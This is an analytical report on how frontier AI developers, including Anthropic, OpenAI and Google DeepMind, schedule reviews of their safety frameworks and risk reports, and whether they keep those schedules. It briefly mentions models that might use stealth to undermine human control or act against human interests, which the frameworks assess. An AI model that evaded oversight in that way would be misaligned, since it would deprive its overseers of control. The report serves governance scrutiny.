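# Review schedules for AI safety frameworks: what frontier developers promise and whether they keep to it

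## What a review commitment is and what would count as keeping it

Frontier developers are companies that train AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. Between September 2023 and December 2025, twelve AI companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, published safety frameworks, which are policies on how a company assesses and limits severe risks from its models, such as help with making biological weapons. Because models change quickly, companies usually add a review commitment, which is a promise to revisit the framework at set intervals or when something important happens. Some companies make similar promises about safety reports on their models.

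A promise to review a framework is hard to check. If a company reviews its framework, decides that nothing needs to change, and publishes nothing, outsiders cannot distinguish it from a company that forgot to do the review.

### Three documents and how they age

In a safety framework, a company usually names dangerous capabilities and sets a threshold for each. It tests its models to see how close they come. If a model reaches a threshold, the company must have stronger safeguards in place, and if it cannot provide them, it holds the model back. METR, a research non-profit, proposed the idea in 2023. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found capability thresholds in nine of twelve frameworks and some language about updating the framework in all twelve.

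Frameworks become outdated when models acquire abilities that nobody planned for. Announcing the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), Anthropic (2026) recalled that language models were essentially chat interfaces when it wrote the first version in September 2023. Models now browse the web, run code and operate computers. Tests also become less informative as models improve. Anthropic's models came to pass most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results did not prove that it was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to learn more, but more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

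A system card (some companies call it a model card) is the document about safety and capabilities that a company publishes with a particular model. It describes the model as the company tested it, but the company may later let customers train the model further, release its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) or add major features. In a passage that METR quotes, OpenAI counts such changes as grounds for a new assessment when the existing reports no longer reasonably apply.

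Anthropic also publishes periodic Risk Reports on the catastrophic risks of its models taken together. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) requires one every three to six months, regardless of what the company releases in between. The reports overlap with the system cards but add an overall judgment of risk and the company's reasons for thinking that the benefits justify that risk. Anthropic claims that each report is complete up to a coverage date, which may be no more than 30 days before publication. The information in a report can therefore be a month old at publication and about seven months old when the next report replaces it.

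A developer's risk assessment can change within seven months. In its August 2026 report, Anthropic raised its rating for the risk of models tampering with an organisation's systems or decisions from "very low" to "low", according to SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026). The company cited recent cybersecurity incidents and described two internal models newer than any it had released. In the August report, it also disclosed that its bioweapon filters had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors and downgraded its own February verdict, according to Constantin's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026).

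### From the first frameworks to Seoul

*Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes Anthropic's policy of 19 September 2023 as the first of its kind. Anthropic says OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months. Governments were also pressing for such policies. Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta published outlines of their safety policies before the AI Safety Summit that Britain hosted in November 2023, according to the UK government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*.

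The developers' common promise is the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies from the United States, China, the United Arab Emirates and elsewhere signed at the AI Seoul Summit on 21 May 2024. The British and South Korean governments had secured the commitments. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) gave the deadline for the safety frameworks as the next summit, in France in early 2025. Four more companies joined later. In December 2025, METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, showed twelve published frameworks and six signatories with none, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI. IBM had summarised its existing practices instead, and Samsung had published a framework for on-device AI.

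The Seoul commitments, archived in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), are firmer about publishing a framework than about what comes after. The only deadline is for signatories to publish a framework focused on severe risks by the French summit. They noted that their approaches "may evolve in the future" and promised to explain any changes, with reasons, in public updates. Under paragraph VI, they are to keep "continuously reviewing" their internal accountability and governance frameworks, the arrangements for carrying out the safety work, and to assign people and resources to it. Under paragraph VII, they are to tell the public how they carry all this out, except where that would increase risk or expose commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit. Under paragraph VIII, they are to explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in assessing the framework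 and the company's adherence to it.

The Seoul signatories did not agree to a review interval. A signatory that published its framework on time in early 2025 and never reviewed it would be hard to accuse of breaking its commitments, unless someone could show that its practice had changed without a public update. Any review schedule had to come from individual companies or, later, from the law.

### The parts of a review commitment

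A usable review commitment specifies what the company will review, how often, what event would trigger an early review, what output will prove that the review took place, and who will check.

A company may promise to review its framework, a model's test results, its safeguards, or its own adherence to its rules. It matters which of these a commitment covers, because a company can review one on time and be a year behind on another.

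The cadence is the stated interval between reviews. "Regularly" and "continuously" are not cadences, because they set no date after which the company is late. "Approximately annual", the phrase Anthropic uses for one of its outside checks, is better but still imprecise. Thirteen months probably keeps the commitment and twenty months does not, but people will disagree about some intervals in between. The commitment also needs to state whether the interval starts at publication, on the day the framework took effect, or at the last review. Anthropic found in 2024 that its own definition of an evaluation interval was ambiguous and had to rewrite it.

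A trigger is an event that makes a review due regardless of the date. Magic, a coding-AI company, said it would add a full set of dangerous-capability tests to its policy once its models passed 50% on a coding benchmark called LiveCodeBench. Most triggers depend on judgment instead of a score. Anthropic, for example, promises to publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses certain risks well beyond those it has already analysed in public. The deadline is precise, but it runs from a determination that Anthropic makes in private.

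The output required depends first on whether the company promised a review or an update. A review examines whether the document is still adequate and may end in no change, while an update is a published change. In the wording that METR collected in December 2025, OpenAI promises to "review and potentially update" its framework at least once a year, while Google DeepMind says that its framework "will be updated" at least once a year. If both companies published nothing for fourteen months, Google DeepMind would have missed its deadline, but OpenAI may have kept its promise by reviewing its framework and leaving it unchanged. A changelog entry or a dated note that says "reviewed, no change" would show that the review had happened, and would take very little effort.

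A board, an outside firm or a regulator may check whether a developer kept its commitment, but some commitments may have no checker. Anthropic promises to commission a third-party review of its procedural compliance about once a year. This compliance review examines whether the company followed the steps in its policy, not whether its risk judgments were right. A clean result would be good evidence that a review of the framework took place but no evidence of that review's quality.

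### An invented case

Larkfield, an invented company, publishes its safety framework on 1 March 2025. It promises to review the framework at least every twelve months, and sooner if it releases a substantially more capable model. It will post a dated note on the result of each review, and an outside auditor will confirm that the review took place. The first review is therefore due by 1 March 2026.

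| What the public sees | Verdict |
|---|---|
| On 20 February 2026 Larkfield posts a note: its safety committee examined every threshold and changed none. The auditor confirms this. | Kept, although not a word of the framework is different |
| The same note appears on 15 April 2026. | Missed, by 45 days |
| No note has appeared by the end of 2026. | Missed, even if the committee did meet, because Larkfield promised a note |
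| Larkfield releases a new model on 10 September 2025, calls the gain in capability modest, and holds no early review. | Impossible to judge: Larkfield never defined "substantially" |
| On 10 February 2026 Larkfield replaces "twelve months" with "eighteen months". | Nothing is due until 1 September 2026 |

Without the note and the auditor, Larkfield's only promise would be to review its framework at least once a year. If 1 March 2026 passed with no announcement, outsiders could not tell whether the committee had met and changed nothing or had not met at all. Even a new version on 1 June would not settle the question, because Larkfield might have finished its review in February and spent three months drafting, or it might have started the review in May.

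The promises in the last row of the table pose a different problem, because companies write them themselves and can rewrite them. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post of personal views on Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite, points out that the company could always revise its policy, however binding it may have looked from outside. The fairest test is probably to hold a company to the wording in force on the day a review fell due, and to record separately any extension it granted itself beforehand. An extension granted after the due date counts as a missed date. The test only works if old versions stay available. Anthropic keeps its earlier versions online and logs the changes between them.

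### Fixed dates or triggers

A trigger prompts a review only if the specified event happens and someone inside the company recognises it, whereas a calendar date arrives regardless. Many frameworks combine the two. Naver, the South Korean internet company, aims to evaluate its systems every quarter, and sooner if performance has increased sixfold. Developers can also use a date in place of a change that nobody knows how to measure. Anthropic's 2025 policy called for a reassessment after six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated, and the company explained that it used calendar time because it had no metric for their effect.

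The main argument for fixed dates is that review work has no natural deadline, so companies will usually put it off in favour of product launches, which do. Anthropic argues in its policy that public goals create a "forcing function" for work that needs several teams and can run against commercial priorities. It also credits earlier versions of the RSP with pushing it to build better filters against chemical and biological misuse. This is Anthropic's own account, and it concerns conditions for launching a model more than dates for reviewing a policy. A closer case comes from its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of dated safety goals that Anthropic says are not hard commitments. One goal was to build, by 1 January 2027, an internal method for finding jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards) at least as productive as all the outsiders in its bug bounty programme combined. The promised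 output was a report comparing the two sets of findings. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* gives 6 October 2026 as the completion date, nearly three months early. Anthropic both set the goal and judged whether it had been met, and the work might have gone just as fast without a date, but the date and the promised report can at least be checked.

A review due on a fixed date also does not depend on the developer admitting that a trigger has been met. Williams and Freund summarise Anthropic's complaint about its own old policy, which was that reaching a threshold would set off very costly safeguards or even a pause, so the company had a reason not to declare that it had reached one. Triggers for reviews have the same weakness on a smaller scale. Larkfield could avoid a triggered review by deciding that a model is not "substantially more capable", but that decision would not affect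 a review due on 1 March.

One worry about fixed dates is that they lead to rushed work. Anthropic (2026) keeps on its policy page an October 2024 review of its first year under the policy, in which it admitted finishing a round of evaluations three days late. It said the delay had made the evaluations better, and it lengthened the interval between them to avoid "lower-quality, rushed elicitation", where elicitation means drawing out everything a model can do. The explanation suits Anthropic, but it is plausible, because hurried testers tend to miss abilities and make a model look safer than it is.

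Empty reviews should worry everyone else more than they worry some compliance officers, because a company can hold a one-hour meeting on 28 February, record "no change" and keep its promise in full.

A check on procedure alone would pass a superficial review. A review can also fall due before the evidence is ready, as it would for a company still waiting on a laboratory trial. Both problems are smaller if the developer promises to report what the reviewers examined and what they lacked the time or evidence to settle. Outsiders learn more from an on-time review that includes its gaps than from a complete one that arrives after the next model.

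### What the evidence can show

The wording of a promise shows what is due and when, but not whether the company did it. Dated versions of a framework prove that it was updated, but they don't show reviews that ended in no change. Publication dates are good evidence of whether safety reports were late, though only for reports the company promised to make public. Companies can admit lapses that nobody else could see, but they choose which ones to admit. Outside reviews and scorecards are more independent, but they depend on what the company publishes or agrees to share. Laws can make a voluntary deadline binding, although companies send some of the resulting reports only to a regulator.

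## The schedules companies have published, compared

OpenAI and Google DeepMind promise to review their safety frameworks at least once a year. Anthropic makes no such promise, but it is the only one of the three that commits to publishing a safety report on a fixed schedule. The report's due date is also the only recurring deadline in their current frameworks that an outsider could tell had been missed from the date alone.

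The terms come from four documents. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 on 8 July 2026, and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) reached version 3.1 on 17 April. OpenAI has two frameworks in force. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the company's own account of how it handles the most severe risks. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, published on 28 May 2026, explains how the company meets legal requirements in California and the European Union. In the table, "none stated" means the company gives no interval.

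| Document | Review of the framework | Model evaluations | Safety reports | Who approves changes | Strength of the verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4, 8 July 2026 | None stated | None stated; results go into each Risk Report | Risk Report every 3 to 6 months; extra analyses on two triggers, one with a 30-day limit | Board, in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust | "Will" publish reports; "will continually update" the policy |
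| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework 2, 15 April 2025 | At least once a year | Before each covered deployment | For "major deployments"; none stated otherwise | Company leadership, on the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation; the board can reverse it | "Will review and potentially update" |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework, 28 May 2026 | At least every 12 months | Before deployment; lighter tests at trigger points | Details when a model launches; a decision every 6 months on updating Model Reports | Legal function oversees; two board-level bodies see material changes | "Will" assess the framework; "may" run the lighter tests |
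| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework 3.1, 17 April 2026 | At least once a year, sooner if its adequacy or the company's adherence is in doubt | Before a new frontier model's first external deployment, then after material gains in capability | None stated | "Appropriate corporate governance bodies", which it does not name | "Will" review; "may" update |

### Reviewing the framework

Anthropic calls its policy a living document that it will continually update. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of implementing the policy, proposes changes as needed. A fixed interval would have made no difference in 2026, since the company rewrote the policy in February and had amended it four more times by July. Some of the amendments fixed gaps that people had found in the text. For example, one threshold concerns AI systems that dramatically speed up AI research, and it was unclear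 whether a model would cross it if overall progress held steady but would have been far slower without AI tools. Anthropic decided that it would not, revised the definition, and conceded that the threshold had been hard to put into practice.

The lack of a set interval would matter more if Anthropic revised its policy less often. The company could leave version 3.4 unchanged until 2029 without missing any deadline in it. It promises regular internal reviews of how it implements the policy, without saying how often, and a third-party review about once a year. But the third-party review covers only procedure, so a reviewer in 2028 would have no reason to ask whether a threshold written in 2026 still made sense.

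OpenAI also calls its Preparedness Framework a living document. It says the framework "will be updated" and that the company will "review and potentially update" it at least once a year. OpenAI therefore commits to a review every year, but to an update only at some unspecified time. OpenAI does not say when the year starts. If the year runs from the date on the framework's first page, the first review was due by 15 April 2026.

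The newer document, OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, is more careful about this. OpenAI promises to assess the framework at least once every twelve months, counted from the effective dates of California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Those dates differ, so OpenAI has two annual deadlines, but it could meet both with one assessment a year if it kept to the earlier anniversary.

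Assessing the Frontier Governance Framework does not replace reviewing the Preparedness Framework. When it announced the new document, OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. The two documents also cover different risks. Harmful manipulation is one of four risk categories in the 2026 document, whereas OpenAI dropped persuasion from the Preparedness Framework in 2025. The company could update the legal text every year while the Preparedness Framework became outdated.

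OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that it expected to update the Preparedness Framework again before any of its models reached the Critical threshold, the higher of the framework's two thresholds, High and Critical. For Critical models, the framework lists no worked-out safeguards, only an instruction to halt further development until OpenAI has specified some.

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it had preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. The company was still rewriting its framework that day, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that OpenAI was doing so because its models were approaching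 or crossing thresholds in a document much of which dated back to 2023. No new version appears to have come out by early October. OpenAI broke no promise, because it had written "expect", but it had planned to have the new rules ready before the model.

In December 2025 Google DeepMind was still promising to update its framework every year. Under version 3.1, the framework "will be reviewed" at least once a year, after which the company "may" update it. This promise is easier to keep because the company no longer has to publish anything. The list of changes in version 3.1 does not mention the switch from updating to reviewing. The change is defensible, since a company that must update every year may end up making cosmetic edits, but Google DeepMind could easily have added a promise to publish the result of each review.

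Google DeepMind's description of what its review will cover is better than average. The review will assess whether the framework is still appropriate for managing the risks and whether the company has adhered to it. Google DeepMind will bring the review forward if there are reasonable grounds to think that the framework's appropriateness or the company's adherence has been "materially undermined". The adherence check is worth having because a company that reviews only the text of its framework can miss that nobody is following it. However, Google DeepMind doesn't promise to share the findings with anyone outside the company.

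The April revision, version 3.1, was easy to overlook. Google DeepMind announced it by adding a short section and an "Updated April 17, 2026" line to *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025), the blog post that had presented version 3.0 the previous September. The company's main page on the subject, *The Frontier Safety Framework*, also shows version 3.1. The new version added "tracked capability levels", lower thresholds meant to catch less extreme risks sooner. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), dated October, assesses that model against both the tracked levels and the older critical ones, so the company was still using version 3.1's structure this month.

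Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and xAI first set out their review terms in February 2025, around the time of the French summit. Microsoft promised to discuss every six months how its framework might need to improve. That is more frequent than any other company's review, but outsiders can't observe the discussions. Amazon promised to revisit its framework at least annually. Meta expected to update its own but gave no interval. xAI published a draft and promised an updated version within three months, but scheduled nothing after that. California has since made an annual review a legal duty for the largest developers, so the gaps in these early texts probably matter less than they did.

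### Testing the models

Frontier developers mostly tie their capability tests to events, above all the release of a model. Anthropic also used to require tests after six months' worth of accumulated improvements or a fourfold increase in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms). Version 3.4 of its framework has neither rule. Anthropic now promises to document evaluation results for each covered model in its Risk Reports, so the tests roughly follow the reports' schedule, but it sets no maximum age for the results.

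Before deployment, OpenAI runs a suite of automated tests on every frontier model it plans to release and on any AI agent that represents a substantial increase in capability, even if only its own staff will use the agent. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders, which can accept them or ask for slower and more expensive work, such as laboratory studies or testing by outsiders.

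It is less clear which smaller changes are covered. An incremental update is covered if it brings an unexpectedly significant increase in capability, but it isn't obvious how OpenAI would notice such an increase before running the tests. The Safety Advisory Group settles unclear cases. In the newer framework, OpenAI says it "may, from time to time" run lighter evaluations when it releases an updated model or has reason to think a model's risks have changed. Those evaluations would help, but OpenAI doesn't commit to a date for them.

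Google DeepMind conducts a full assessment before the first external deployment of a new frontier model. After later rounds of training, it makes a quicker check of measures such as the model's size and its scores on general benchmarks. It repeats the full assessment only if the model has gained meaningful capabilities or performance and the company believes that the gain could undermine its reasons for calling the risk acceptable.

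Google DeepMind sets an alert threshold below the critical threshold to catch models that might otherwise cross the critical one between full assessments. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a score of 80 on some test marks the dangerous level, and that the company expects models to gain no more than 10 points before the next assessment. It would set the alert at 70. If a model scored 72, the company would analyse the risk and prepare a response, even though the model was still below the dangerous level. If models began gaining 15 points between assessments, the 10-point margin would be too small. Google DeepMind says it may then test more often or move the alert.

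This is a reasonable way to run a schedule without dates, because the margin serves the same purpose as a short interval between reviews. But it depends on the company forecasting the pace of progress correctly, and a fixed date would be most useful when progress is faster than forecast.

A schedule based on releases can miss a model that a company uses internally for months without releasing it. OpenAI deals with this by covering some internal agents. Google DeepMind promises "periodic" assessments of the remaining risk once a model is good enough at stealth and at understanding its own situation that the company can't rule out the model undermining human control. Those assessments take high-risk internal uses into account, but Google DeepMind doesn't say how often they happen. Naver aims to evaluate its systems every quarter, which is cruder but doesn't depend on anyone releasing a model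 or noticing a change in one.

Google DeepMind also allows itself to skip the full assessment for a low-risk external deployment, such as giving a model to a few trusted testers, if the relevant internal body accepts the risk. So the fact that people outside Google are using a model doesn't mean the full assessment is complete.

### When reports are due

Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months, even if nothing has changed. OpenAI only has to decide every six months whether to update the Model Reports for its most capable models. Model Reports are the safety documents that signatories of the EU code give to the EU's AI Office, so the public may not see an update even if OpenAI makes one.

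OpenAI will not consider an update necessary in any of three cases:

- the model's capabilities have not materially changed since the last update;
- OpenAI plans to release a more capable model in less than a month;
- the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" under the EU code.

Each exemption makes some sense. There is little point in rewriting a report on a model that a better one will replace in three weeks. But customers may keep using the old model after the new one arrives, and OpenAI does not say what happens if the release slips. A company that releases stronger models every few months will also often be within a month of its next release.

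Separately from the six-month decision, OpenAI will update a Model Report as appropriate if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the basis for accepting the model's risks has been materially undermined. Its examples are a serious incident, a material change in capabilities through further training, and a new use that raises the risk. This trigger is probably more valuable than the six-month decision because it covers the cases where an old report would mislead readers, but it depends entirely on OpenAI's own judgment of the evidence.

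Anthropic also has triggers alongside its regular reports. A Risk Report covers every model Anthropic has released by the coverage date. It also covers internal models that the company judges could pose significantly greater risks than the models in earlier reports, either because they might act against human interests in high-stakes settings or because they could automate research. Any model Anthropic deploys internally for large-scale, fully autonomous research counts automatically. This automatic rule is useful because it depends on how the company uses a model, which is easier to establish than how dangerous the model is.

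Between regular reports, Anthropic must publish an analysis of any model it releases publicly that is significantly more capable than all those whose risks it has already analysed in public. It must also publish one within 30 days of finding that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks than all those it has analysed.

Suppose Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on 1 March. The next one is due by 1 September. On 10 April its staff determine that a new internal model poses much greater risks of automated research than anything Anthropic has written about, so an analysis is due by 10 May. On 1 June the company releases a different model that is far more capable than any it has analysed. That release also requires an analysis, and a thorough system card would presumably be enough. If the May analysis had covered a model just as capable and dangerous, the June release would not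 require another.

Anthropic sets no deadline for making the determination, so staff who were unsure about the internal model could keep studying it through April and May without starting the 30-day period.

Version 3.4 also slightly relaxed the requirements for regular reports by introducing the coverage date, so that Anthropic's writers would not have to incorporate very recent changes at short notice. Anthropic said it wanted the reports to be more thorough than system cards and to stay applicable for several months. It accepted slightly older information in exchange for better analysis, and left the publication deadline unchanged.

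Anthropic also promises to use each Risk Report to review the period since the previous one. It will describe noteworthy cases in which its safeguards departed from the previous report's account, including temporary lapses. It will explain its decisions to deploy certain internal models and say whether those decisions still look reasonable. It will also list changes to its Frontier Safety Roadmap and any goals it failed to meet. These rules require Anthropic to account for its own conduct at least twice a year, on dates not chosen to suit the news. Neither OpenAI nor Google DeepMind promises the public anything similar.

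Outside review of Anthropic's Risk Reports follows a set timetable only in some cases. A full external review is required when a report covers a model that has crossed the company's threshold for automated AI research and the public version leaves out information that matters for judging the overall risk. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of Anthropic's directors, can also request a review. In either case, Anthropic sends the report to the reviewers within a week of submitting it to its board and the Trust. It asks them to comment publicly within 30 days of receiving the report, though it does not control when they finish. Otherwise, Anthropic says that it will "work toward" regular external review and calls the practice an experiment.

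OpenAI's commitments on public reports apply to individual models. In the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI promises to release information about its test results for "major deployments", but it doesn't define "major" or set a deadline, so a summary published three months after launch would arguably comply. OpenAI is firmer in its newer compliance framework, where it says it publishes details of its assessments in system cards or other reports "when a model launches". That makes the compliance framework the better document to cite for anyone who wants to hold the company to a date.

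Google DeepMind's framework sets no schedule for public safety reports. If a model reaches a critical threshold and poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety, the company aims to share relevant information with government authorities, and it may also tell other organisations. Google does publish detailed safety reports on its models, as it did this month for Gemini 4 Argon, but it could stop without breaching the framework.

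### Who can change the dates

How firmly a schedule binds a company depends partly on how easily the company can change it. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic must publish the new version, with a changelog recording the differences, on or before the day it takes effect. Because it promises no notice period, the board could lengthen the interval between Risk Reports the day before one was due, as long as Anthropic published the change by the time it took effect.

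OpenAI has up to 30 days after a material update to its Frontier Governance Framework to publish a changelog justifying the changes. A changed rule could therefore apply for a month before outsiders learned about it, and they might never learn about a change that OpenAI considered immaterial. OpenAI's legal team runs the process and decides which updates the framework needs. Material updates go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and to the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary, which is responsible for compliance with the EU code.

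Proposed changes to the Preparedness Framework go instead to the Safety Advisory Group, which reviews them and makes a recommendation. OpenAI's leadership, meaning the chief executive or a designee, then decides. The group has no veto, and leadership can act without it, but the board can reverse the decision. Safety specialists therefore advise on this document while lawyers oversee the other, which may be another reason for the two to diverge.

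Google DeepMind says only that the appropriate governance bodies will review the updated framework and the assessment behind it. It does publish the dates of its four versions and links to the earlier ones, so anyone can compare the old wording with the new.

### How firm the wording is

All three companies use "will" for most of their timing promises, so the verb is less informative than the words that follow it. Anthropic "will regularly" review its implementation of the policy, and OpenAI "will periodically" look at the latest research on certain emerging risks, but neither phrase sets a date. A promise such as "we intend to publish a report by 1 September" would be more useful, despite its weaker verb.

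OpenAI and Google DeepMind tend to use "will" for internal steps and softer words for results outsiders would see. Google DeepMind says it will review its framework and may update it. OpenAI says it will determine whether to update a Model Report, then lists cases in which it won't. The softer wording may just be prudent, since no company can know in advance whether a review will find anything to change, but it means outsiders cannot see the steps to which the companies firmly commit.

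The main exception to this hedged wording is Anthropic's commitment that it "will publish" Risk Reports within a stated interval. Elsewhere Anthropic hedges as the other companies do. It will "strive to avoid" weakening its Roadmap goals merely because it cannot meet them, and it "may" require external reviews to finish before its board considers a report. This wording is honest about the company's uncertainty, but it makes the company hard to hold to its commitments.

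Terms such as "material" and "significantly" may matter more than the verbs in these commitments. Anthropic must do an extra analysis when a model is significantly more capable than its predecessors. OpenAI must publish a changelog after a material update, and Google DeepMind must do a new assessment after a material gain in capability. None of the three defines these terms numerically, so each company decides for itself whether the requirement applies.

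### What an outsider could check

Anthropic's schedule for its Risk Report is the easiest promise to check, because the company has to publish the report, the publication date is visible, and the six-month limit is clear. Readers can also check whether a report was published more than 30 days after its coverage date. Checking the contents takes more work, but a reader could compare two consecutive reports and look for a change in safeguards that the later one should have mentioned.

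Outsiders can check several other promises only in part. They can see whether a system card accompanied a launch, but they rely on the company's word that testing came first. They can see when OpenAI posts a changelog, but they need the date of the underlying decision to tell whether the changelog appeared within 30 days. To tell whether Anthropic published an analysis of an internal model on time, they need to know when its staff reached their determination. Anthropic could print that date in the analysis, though its policy doesn't require it.

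Outsiders can't see whether companies meet the remaining deadlines. These include the annual reviews at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, as well as OpenAI's assessment of its newer framework every twelve months and its decision on Model Reports every six months. Outsiders also can't see the quarterly updates that Anthropic promises its board on reports of possible noncompliance. Anthropic's outside compliance review is hard to verify too, because the company promises to commission one but doesn't promise to publish the findings or name the reviewer.

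Employees are better placed than the public to know whether a company has kept to its review schedule. Anthropic shares the complete Risk Report with at least 200 members of staff and gives them more than one person to whom they can report a suspected breach, anonymously if they prefer. At OpenAI, any employee can raise concerns about violations of the Preparedness Framework and request summaries of a model's test results and the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation. People outside a company might still not hear about a missed annual review, although Anthropic also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former staff from raising safety concerns publicly.

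Companies can do more or less than these documents say. Google publishes model reports that its framework doesn't promise, while OpenAI reported a possibly Critical model before it had finished the update it expected to come first. It is less clear whether OpenAI carried out its annual review of the Preparedness Framework. Six weeks after the review fell due, OpenAI described the framework as still the foundation of its approach. Someone had presumably considered whether the old text was good enough to keep, but the announcement does not mention a review.

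## Framework versions against the calendar

A new version is the clearest public sign that a company has revisited its safety framework. OpenAI last published a new version of its Preparedness Framework on 15 April 2025. That version had been in force for 540 days by 7 October 2026, although OpenAI had promised to review the framework at least once a year. Anthropic published five versions of its policy between February and July 2026 alone, and Google DeepMind has never gone more than 263 days between versions.

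A company can review a framework without changing it, or change it without much of a review, so those numbers are not a ranking of the companies. Only one gap between versions, xAI's, clearly broke a promise.

| Company | From one version to the next | Days | Promise about the framework at the time | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1.0 (19 September 2023) to 2.0 (15 October 2024) | 392 | No interval | Cannot be judged |
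| Anthropic | 2.0 to 2.1 (31 March 2025) | 167 | No interval | Cannot be judged |
| Anthropic | 2.1 to 2.2 (14 May 2025) | 44 | No interval, one trigger | Cannot be judged |
| Anthropic | 2.2 to 3.0 (24 February 2026) | 286 | No interval, one trigger | Cannot be judged |
| Anthropic | 3.0 to 3.1 (2 April 2026) | 37 | No interval | Cannot be judged |
| Anthropic | 3.1 to 3.2 (29 April 2026) | 27 | No interval | Cannot be judged |
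| Anthropic | 3.2 to 3.3 (26 May 2026) | 27 | No interval | Cannot be judged |
| Anthropic | 3.3 to 3.4 (8 July 2026) | 43 | No interval | Cannot be judged |
| OpenAI | 1 (18 December 2023) to 2 (15 April 2025) | 484 | A "living document" | Cannot be judged |
| OpenAI | 2 to 7 October 2026, with no successor | 540 so far | Review at least once a year | Cannot be judged |
| Google DeepMind | 1.0 (17 May 2024) to 2.0 (4 February 2025) | 263 | No limit shorter than a year | Kept |
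| Google DeepMind | 2.0 to 3.0 (22 September 2025) | 230 | No limit shorter than a year | Kept |
| Google DeepMind | 3.0 to 3.1 (17 April 2026) | 207 | Update at least once a year | Kept |
| xAI | Draft (10 February 2025) to final (20 August 2025) | 191 | Updated version within three months | Missed by 102 days |
| Amazon | First version, February 2025 | – | Revisit at least once a year | Cannot be judged |
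| Microsoft | First version, February 2025 | – | Discuss improvements every six months | Cannot be judged |
| Meta | First version, February 2025 | – | Update expected, no interval | Cannot be judged |

Anthropic's dates are when each version took effect. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both list their versions with dates, so anyone can redo most of the arithmetic.

Anthropic set intervals for testing its models but none for reviewing the policy itself, so no gap between versions could count as late. It came closest to setting a due date in version 2.1, where it promised to re-evaluate its capability thresholds whenever it upgraded to a new set of safeguards. A re-evaluation came due in May 2025, when it upgraded to the stricter set it calls ASL-3, which is mainly meant to stop people from using its models to make chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic's policy page has no entry between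 14 May 2025 and 10 February 2026. Version 3.0, published two weeks after the February entry, reworked the thresholds and may have been the re-evaluation, but nobody outside the company can say when the work began.

OpenAI is harder to give the benefit of the doubt because it did name a review interval. On 18 August 2026, 125 days after the first annual review fell due, it announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. A list of versions can't show whether OpenAI missed the review date or reviewed the text by April, found it adequate, and changed its mind within about four months.

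OpenAI's first gap, of 484 days, is weaker grounds for complaint. OpenAI (2023) called the original framework a living document, which suggests frequent changes but sets no deadline for them.

Google DeepMind has the best record of keeping to its schedule. In version 3.0 of its framework, it promised an update every year, and it published one 158 days before the deadline. It has since replaced that promise with one to review the framework annually, so the next deadline, 17 April 2027, could pass without the company publishing anything.

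There is less evidence on the remaining companies. In December 2025, METR's list of frameworks had a "last updated" entry for only four of the twelve companies: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI. The other eight were apparently still using their first versions. Most of these were less than a year old, so the lack of updates is weak evidence against the companies, though Magic's and Naver's dated from 2024. Amazon's first annual revisit was due in February 2026, and under the original wording of Microsoft's framework, the company should have held three of its six-monthly discussions by October 2026. Neither company had promised to publish anything afterwards.

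### Long gaps and short ones

Anthropic's longest gap between versions, the 392 days before version 2.0, ended in one of its most thorough revisions. During that time, the company checked how well it had followed the first policy, found several lapses, and changed the rules on testing, safeguards and governance. The new version shows that a substantial review took place, but not how long it took.

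Version 2.2 came 44 days after the previous version and changed one footnote. The change may have been important, but its date is not evidence that anyone re-examined the rest of the policy.

A developer may also revise a framework quickly to clarify it. Version 3.1 of Anthropic's framework came 37 days after version 3.0 because readers had noticed unclear language. One threshold covered AI systems that could compress two years of AI progress into one. Readers could take that to mean that AI capabilities overall were advancing twice as fast, which is what Anthropic said it meant, or that researchers were twice as productive.

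The two readings can lead to different conclusions about the same model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI tools double each researcher's output, but a shortage of computing power limits the speedup in capabilities to 30%. The model behind those tools would cross the threshold on the productivity reading but fall well short of it on Anthropic's. The correction was useful, but a company that had written the threshold clearly the first time would have had one fewer version and a longer average gap between versions.

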